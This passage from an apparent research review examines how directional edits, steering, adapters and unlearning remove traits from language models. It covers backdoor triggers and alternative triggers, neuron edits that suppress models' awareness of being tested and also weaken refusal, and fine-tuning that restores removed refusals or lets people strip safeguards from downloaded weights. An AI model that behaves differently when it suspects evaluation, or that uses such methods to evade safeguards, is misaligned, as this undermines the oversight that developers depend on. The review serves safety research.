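|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| Add 4 (preventative steering) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Project out r | 0 | 0 | 1 |
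| Subtract 4 | −3 | +8 | 9 |

Preventative steering and projection both leave the component at 1. Subtracting the direction backfires, because the model learns to compensate and keeps the compensation after the subtraction stops. Something similar may have happened in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf describes. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. The experiment used only one training run per condition.

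*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new approach and compares it with these methods. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original weights fixed. The researchers first train an inoculation adapter to learn only the unwanted trait. They then attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real data. Finally, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. The approach relies on the same reasoning as preventative steering, but trained weights, rather than a single vector, supply the unwanted trait.

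The comparison covered nine setups and five model families. In each setup, the data taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together, such as answering in French while giving dangerous sports advice. This design addresses the problem with Nadaf's result, because a method that blocked learning in general would also keep the model from learning the wanted trait.

On average, CAFT gave a worse balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than either preventative steering or inoculation adapters. The inoculation adapters did best overall, and their three versions favored different balances. Control adapters with random weights had almost no effect, so the benefit came from the trait the adapters had learned. In one test on a base model, where the unwanted trait was sycophancy, only the inoculation adapters suppressed it even partially.

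Results differed widely between setups, which the averages don't show, and the confidence intervals are too wide to establish how much better the adapters are. The researchers also didn't tune every method equally. For example, they used only one strength for preventative steering, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. The results are still evidence against the idea that projecting out the right subspace is the most reliable way to prevent a trait.

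### Backdoors

A backdoor poses a different problem because the unwanted behavior appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Developers might find a direction that detects the trigger and assume that deleting that direction will disable the backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) tested this assumption on harmless backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. One three-word phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The researchers trained SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, then looked for latents that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests.

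In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three locations had latents that detected the triggers perfectly or almost perfectly, but removing them had very different effects. In one test, removing the selected attention latents, including one with a perfect detection score, had no effect on the French backdoor. Removing latents from the residual stream lowered the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3% and, in another SAE, the rate of German continuations from 92% to zero. An attention block's output is only one contribution to the residual stream, so the trigger's signal can remain in other blocks' outputs.

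Latents near the end of the network were also misleading. They tracked when the model was about to write French, but removing them left the rate of French responses roughly unchanged, at 77% compared with 71% before. The German backdoor reversed the pattern that Vetter and colleagues found. Researchers could remove it easily, but in tests across the network's layers, adding its latents almost never made the model write German. Keeping only latents that could induce the behavior would have discarded the ones that worked best for removal. These experiments set SAE latents to zero at one layer, which is narrower than deleting a direction everywhere.

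Disabling a known trigger doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied image classifiers that attackers had trained to give a chosen label whenever an image contained a trigger. Existing defenses reduced the original trigger's success to chance. The researchers then computed the difference in mean activations between triggered and clean images and searched for small changes to an image that would shift its activations in the same direction. These alternative triggers still worked more than 90% of the time.

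Small, carefully chosen changes can fool many image classifiers that have no backdoor, so some of the alternative triggers might be exploiting ordinary weaknesses rather than the backdoor. Abad and colleagues answer that their triggers move activations along the backdoor's direction. They recommend that defenses target this direction instead of the trigger. But the defenses they tested mostly retrained the classifier, so the results don't show that deleting the direction would be enough.

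Results in language models are more mixed. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, gave six models up to eight backdoors each, then fine-tuned them to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. But two backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence kept working almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Further training on clean text alone disabled none of them. Removing one backdoor can therefore disable others that developers don't know about, but developers can't assume it has, even when the known trigger no longer works.

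### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Developers also use directions to study how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Models sometimes recognize a safety test, which is called evaluation awareness, and they may behave better because of it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all describe evaluation awareness. In a case Anthropic reported in 2026, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

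One response is to steer the model away from evaluation awareness and repeat the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) cites several sources in which safety-related behavior changed when researchers steered this way, including the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The usual interpretation is that the model behaves differently because it no longer suspects a test. But if the steering direction overlaps with the refusal direction, steering could weaken refusal directly.

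The direction may also be a poor predictor of what a model says. Heidari and colleagues computed one from pairs of prompts that described the user as either a real person or an evaluator. In six models, it distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance at the best layer, but it barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested. Steering toward "evaluation" made models mention it more, but steering the other way did not consistently make them mention it less. This was largely a floor effect, since at least 94% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness before steering.

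Feng and colleagues found that between 12.6% and 51.8% of the written reasoning they examined mentioned being tested, depending on the model and benchmark. They identified neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences from the same reasoning, then held 5,000 of these neurons at their average values from the other sentences. This reduced mentions of testing to at most 1.4%, while editing random neurons had little effect. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, editing 1,000 neurons in QwQ-32B reduced the mentions more than steering along a single direction, which had only a weak effect.

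It is less clear that the model stopped recognizing the tests. A probe for unspoken awareness gave lower scores after the edit, but editing random neurons also lowered them. In measurements taken before the model began reasoning, editing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the score by 1.98, and editing 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop could be a general effect of editing so many neurons.

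Both methods also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. To find out why, Feng and colleagues looked at Δ, the change that the neuron edit makes to an MLP's output. They computed a refusal direction r at each layer and replaced Δ with

Δ − r(r·Δ)

This is the usual projection, applied to the edit instead of the model's activations to remove the edit's refusal component. The model still almost never mentioned being tested, but some of its refusals returned. By comparing the two versions of the edit, the researchers attributed about half of the fall in refusals to the original edit's direct effect on the refusal direction. The absence of written remarks about testing explained at most 4 to 10% of the fall, and the rest came from unspoken awareness of being tested or other internal changes.

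About half of the fall in refusals after this edit came from weakening refusal directly. The true share could be higher, because Feng and colleagues preserved only one refusal direction per layer and acknowledge that such directions don't capture everything that controls refusal. A developer might take the whole fall as evidence that the model behaves worse when it believes no one is testing it. Steering could cause the same mistake if its direction overlaps with refusal, but Feng and colleagues measured the overlap only for their neurons.

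## Whether a removed behavior stays removed

Researchers usually test a model right after editing it, but developers often train models further, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Directional unlearning is of little use if ordinary training brings the trait back.

### Ordinary training after an edit

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether weight edits last through further training in five instruction-tuned models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. They edited one copy of each model to remove or weaken its refusal direction, and another to strengthen a direction for brevity. They then trained the edited copies in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to reproduce about 262,000 example replies. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own replies and learned to favor the kind that a separate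 reward model scored highly. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
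| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought back most of the refusals, although the researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of the training examples, roughly 260, were refusals. When they gave the unedited models the same training as a control, the average refusal rate rose only from 90% to 94%. They take this as confirmation that the training reversed the effect of the edit. But four of the five unedited models already refused at least 96% of the requests, so their rates could barely rise, and the control can't show whether training restored the original behavior or taught it anew. Repeating the fine-tuning without the refusal examples would help distinguish the two.

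The two kinds of training differed in too many ways for the results to show that reinforcement learning is less likely to restore a removed behavior. Supervised fine-tuning gave the models written refusals to copy, ran for 1,024 steps and used a learning rate ten times as high. Reinforcement learning used prompts from a different dataset and ran for about 420 steps. It included no written refusals, so a model could learn to refuse only if it happened to refuse and earned a higher reward for it, and the edited models rarely refused. Glass and colleagues therefore don't compare the two methods formally. Their published controls leave out the refusal rates of unedited models after reinforcement learning, which could help show whether that training encouraged refusal at all.

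The brevity edit lasted better on average than the refusal edit. It shortened replies from 108 tokens to 61, and they averaged 69 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which contained few examples that directly opposed brevity. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the share of opposing examples. In SOLAR, however, replies went from 72 tokens back to 128 after supervised fine-tuning, about their original length.

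### The behavior returned but the edit remained

To measure how much of an edit's effect survives training, Glass and colleagues define a preservation ratio. If the refusal rate is R₀ before the edit, R₁ after it and R₂ after further training, then

preservation = (R₀ − R₂) / (R₀ − R₁)

A preservation of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means refusal returned to its original rate. For Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, preservation is (0.98 − 0.45)/(0.98 − 0.04) = 0.56, so training undid 44% of the effect. The average for the five models was 0.31.

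The edit to SOLAR probably still had some effect after the training, although its preservation ratio of −0.04 suggests otherwise. That ratio uses the unedited model's refusal before the training, 0.60, as the baseline, but the same training raised the unedited model's refusal to 0.79. With 0.79 as the baseline, the ratio is (0.79 − 0.62)/(0.79 − 0.04), or 0.23.

A second ratio measures how much of the edit training undid in the weights. For a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, rᵀW records how strongly each of its inputs writes along the direction r, and ‖rᵀW‖ is the length of that vector. The vector recovery ratio is

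ρ = (‖rᵀW₂‖ − ‖rᵀW₁‖) / (‖rᵀW₀‖ − ‖rᵀW₁‖)

with the same numbering as before. In Llama-3-8B the edit removed the direction completely, so ‖rᵀW₁‖ is zero and ρ is the fraction of the original strength that returned. The highest value for any model in this condition was 0.0186. Less than 2% of the strength therefore came back in Llama-3-8B, along with 44% of the lost refusals. Over all 20 combinations of model, edit and training method, ρ averaged 0.004, or 0.4%.

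Training changed the weights along r about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but the changes bore little resemblance to what the edit had removed. In the six runs that began with a complete removal, the average cosine between the two was 0.071. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models relearned the behavior in a different way instead of reversing the edit.

That conclusion is likely but not certain, because small changes in weights can have large effects on activations. A matrix W writes rᵀWt along r, which also depends on its input t. Suppose rᵀW₀ and t both have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.05. The original matrix then writes 0.05 along r, and the edit reduces this to zero. If training then adds a change of length 0.02 to rᵀW in the direction of t, the matrix writes 0.02 along r. This is 40% of the original amount, although ρ is only 0.02. The cosine between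 the change and the original weights would be 0.05, close to the 0.071 in the experiment.

This example is extreme, but training tends to produce changes of this kind because the gradient for a matrix is built from the matrix's inputs. Measuring the activations along r after fine-tuning would show how much of the original signal had returned.

### How refusal could come back

If activations still had little component along the original direction after training, refusal must have returned along others. Llama-3-8B refused only 4% of requests just after the edit, so no other route was then strong enough to sustain refusal. This argues against full redundancy, and against self-repair within a single forward pass, which would have worked without training. A better explanation is that training strengthened a weak route. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that can control refusal,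 and Arditi and colleagues found that models respond internally to harmful prompts even before safety training. A few hundred examples might have been enough to connect that internal response to refusal by another path.

An incomplete edit could also explain some of the recovery. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction throughout the three Llama models, but in Qwen and SOLAR they only weakened it, by different amounts in different layers. Training could have made later layers more sensitive to the signal that remained. Qwen and SOLAR had the lowest preservation, at 0.15 and −0.04, compared with 0.38 to 0.56 for the Llama models. But they also differ from the Llama models in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

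The most useful next test would be to ablate the original direction again after fine-tuning. If refusal stopped, that would show the model still depends on that direction. Glass and colleagues expect refusal to continue, which would mean the model produces it another way, but they did not run the test.

A removed behavior can also return when later training reverses the edit. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognize logical clauses, such as four particular inputs all being true. Networks this small let researchers read each clause directly from the weights. The researchers made the networks forget one clause, then fine-tuned them only on the others. The forgotten clause returned in 83% of runs after one unlearning method and in 46% after another.

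Here, the weights moved almost straight back toward their original values. For the forgotten clause, movement along the line of the original edit averaged at least 0.97 of the total movement. If the weights of a four-input clause moved in a random direction, that share would average about 0.42. Both methods had barely changed the weights that encoded the clause, so a small reversal was enough to restore it. A third method trained a new network to imitate the old one on only the remaining clauses. The forgotten clause never returned in the new network unless the researchers trained it on that clause alone.

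These networks are far simpler than language models, and the edits were not projections, but the results still show that a skill can return when the new training data contains no examples of it. The refusal experiment doesn't test this, because its supervised data included refusals.

### What a model does and what it knows

An edit can stop a behavior without deleting the knowledge behind it. A model may still recognize harmful requests after it stops refusing them, or still contain an answer it no longer gives. Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or training data from a trained model, has found many examples of the latter.

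In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) distinguish shallow unlearning, which is evaluated by testing a model's outputs, from deep unlearning, which is evaluated by testing its internal features. They studied image classifiers that had supposedly forgotten one of ten classes. One common method reduced the classifier's accuracy on that class to 0%, but a linear probe trained on its last hidden layer still reached 92.5%, compared with 94.0% in the original network.

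The probe result of 92.5% overstates how much the classifier retained. A probe on the features of a network retrained from scratch without the class still reached 77.4%, because features learned from other images also help to identify the missing class. Only the 15.1-point difference is evidence that information remained.

One of the methods, much like subspace ablation, projects out directions associated with the forgotten images. With one class to forget, it reduced output accuracy to zero and probe accuracy to 61.8%, below the retrained network's. With three classes, the classifier still identified 57.4% of the images it was supposed to forget.

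Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that information can stay hidden in a language model in the same way. When a model turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 5 and 4. A direction that shifts every score equally can therefore carry information that never affects the output.

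To look for hidden information, researchers trained a new output layer, or decoder, on each hidden layer of several unlearned models. These decoders could write out full answers, unlike a probe that chooses between a few labels. In one case, a model gave the wrong year for a party described in a news article, while a decoder reading an earlier layer gave the right one. Decoders also recovered much of the articles' wording from models that had almost stopped reproducing it.

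Brief fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten data brought much of the text back. One unlearning method cut a score for word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.3, and fine-tuning then raised it to 41.5. But after two other methods, the same fine-tuning raised the score to 73.2 and 78.9, well above the original 56.3, so those models must have memorized some of the text anew rather than only recovering it.

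Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reached a more favorable conclusion about unlearning. The method uses a model's activations to identify which of several answers the model represents as correct. When prompts told models to hide answers they knew, it picked the right answer 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 28 to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer. After unlearning, accuracy fell to that lower level, which suggests that unlearning had removed the knowledge.

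The two studies may reach different results because they read activations differently. Dingeto scores each answer along a single direction, which could miss knowledge stored in another form. Both studies included an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representation of the unwanted material. Linear probes had suggested that RMU worked well, but Reisizadeh and colleagues found that their decoders could recover more from models treated with RMU than from models treated with some competing methods. The lower scores in Dingeto's test are therefore good evidence that the model no longer represents the answer in the usual way, but not that the answer is gone. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of the lost knowledge.

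Deleting a direction changes a model's internal representation, so it can remove information that an edit to the output layer would only hide. But it can also damage other features that share the direction. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a small network that compressed 16 features into four dimensions, with features A and B at opposite ends of one axis. Projecting out the axis made B undetectable in the output but more than doubled the error on A. Training only the output layer to suppress B left A unharmed, but restoring a single number in that layer raised the detection score for B from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance.

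When the researchers also let training change the internal representation, restoring that number no longer worked, although more flexible classifiers could still detect traces of B. An edit can therefore fall anywhere between hiding a behavior and deleting it.

Unlearning doesn't avoid the weaknesses of directional methods either. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some knowledge-unlearning methods relied on a direction, and that removing it brought the knowledge back.

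### Removing examples or removing a behavior

"Unlearning" can also mean two different goals. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines untraining as aiming for a model like one retrained from scratch without the specific examples a developer wants to remove, and unlearning as aiming for a model like one retrained without any of the training examples of the same behavior.

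Suppose a model learns to recognize shapes from data with many circles and few stars, and S contains two of the circles and one star. The model still recognizes circles after perfect untraining, because it can learn about them from the remaining circles. After perfect unlearning, it does no better on either shape than a model that never saw circles or stars.

Untraining is the right goal when someone asks a company to delete their personal data. A developer who wants to remove sycophancy or emergent misalignment needs unlearning, because the trait should disappear from every conversation, not just those resembling the prompts used to find the direction. A common privacy test checks whether someone can tell that particular examples were in the training data, but a model could pass that test for every example in S and still show the behavior.

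The definition of unlearning is hard to apply when no identifiable set of examples produced the behavior. Triantafillou and colleagues give edge detection in images as an example. Sycophancy may have the same problem, since a model could pick it up from many kinds of text and feedback. In that case, no retrained model could serve as the standard for complete removal.

### Two judgments on using these edits for safety

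Joad and colleagues found that refusal directions differ between types of request. They write that interventions including activation steering "are not suitable as principled safety mechanisms". They object that steering reduces a complex set of reasons for refusing to one coarse control, which raises refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Glass and colleagues express "cautious optimism" about building edits into models before release, provided that developers retest the behavior, where possible, after further training.

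The two judgments are compatible because an edit can last and still affect the wrong requests. Glass and colleagues ask whether an intervention lasts. Joad and colleagues ask whether it affects only the requests it should, and did not test whether it lasts.

The evidence gives more reason for caution than optimism about whether a removed behavior stays removed. The main encouraging result is that the edit stayed in the weights, but users are affected by the model's behavior, and supervised fine-tuning undid an average of 69% of the refusal edit's effect. Preservation also varied so much between models that a good result in one is little evidence of a good result in another.

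The experiment also gives only indirect evidence about harmful traits, because the behavior that returned was a safeguard. If later training data matters as much as Glass and colleagues believe, an edit against openly malicious advice might last, since ordinary datasets contain little of it. An edit against sycophancy might not last as long, because replies that agree with or praise the user are common in those datasets. No one has yet tested either prediction with their method.

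### What a developer would have to show

Before relying on such an edit, a developer would have to show that it works on kinds of prompts that weren't used to compute the direction. The test must also be large enough to support the claim. If a trait appears in none of 300 replies, its true rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 replies in every million.

The developer would then have to fine-tune the edited model on the kinds of data customers are likely to use, including some data in which a small share of examples show the trait. Varying that share would reveal how large it must be to bring the trait back. An unedited copy should receive the same training, as SOLAR's results show. Ideally, a comparable model that never had the trait should receive it too, because fine-tuning can produce an unwanted trait in almost any model. If the edited model acquires the trait from far fewer examples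 than the comparison model, the edit probably left much of the original mechanism in place.

These tests have to measure behavior. Checking that the direction is still missing from the weights isn't enough, because Glass and colleagues' models began refusing again while the edit was still almost intact.

A claim that the model has lost dangerous knowledge requires stronger evidence than a claim about its behavior. The developer would need to train several kinds of decoders, including nonlinear ones, on the hidden layers and compare the results with those from a model that never learned the material. Without that comparison, the developer couldn't rule out that a successful decoder was relying on related knowledge, as the probe on Gao and colleagues' retrained network did.

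Anyone who trains the model again, or compresses it by storing its weights less precisely, would have to repeat the behavioral tests. Glass and colleagues note that this kind of compression can restore unlearned knowledge. A company that runs a model on its own servers can instead recompute the direction after each round of training and project it out while the model runs. It can't require this of people who download the weights, and they can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards.
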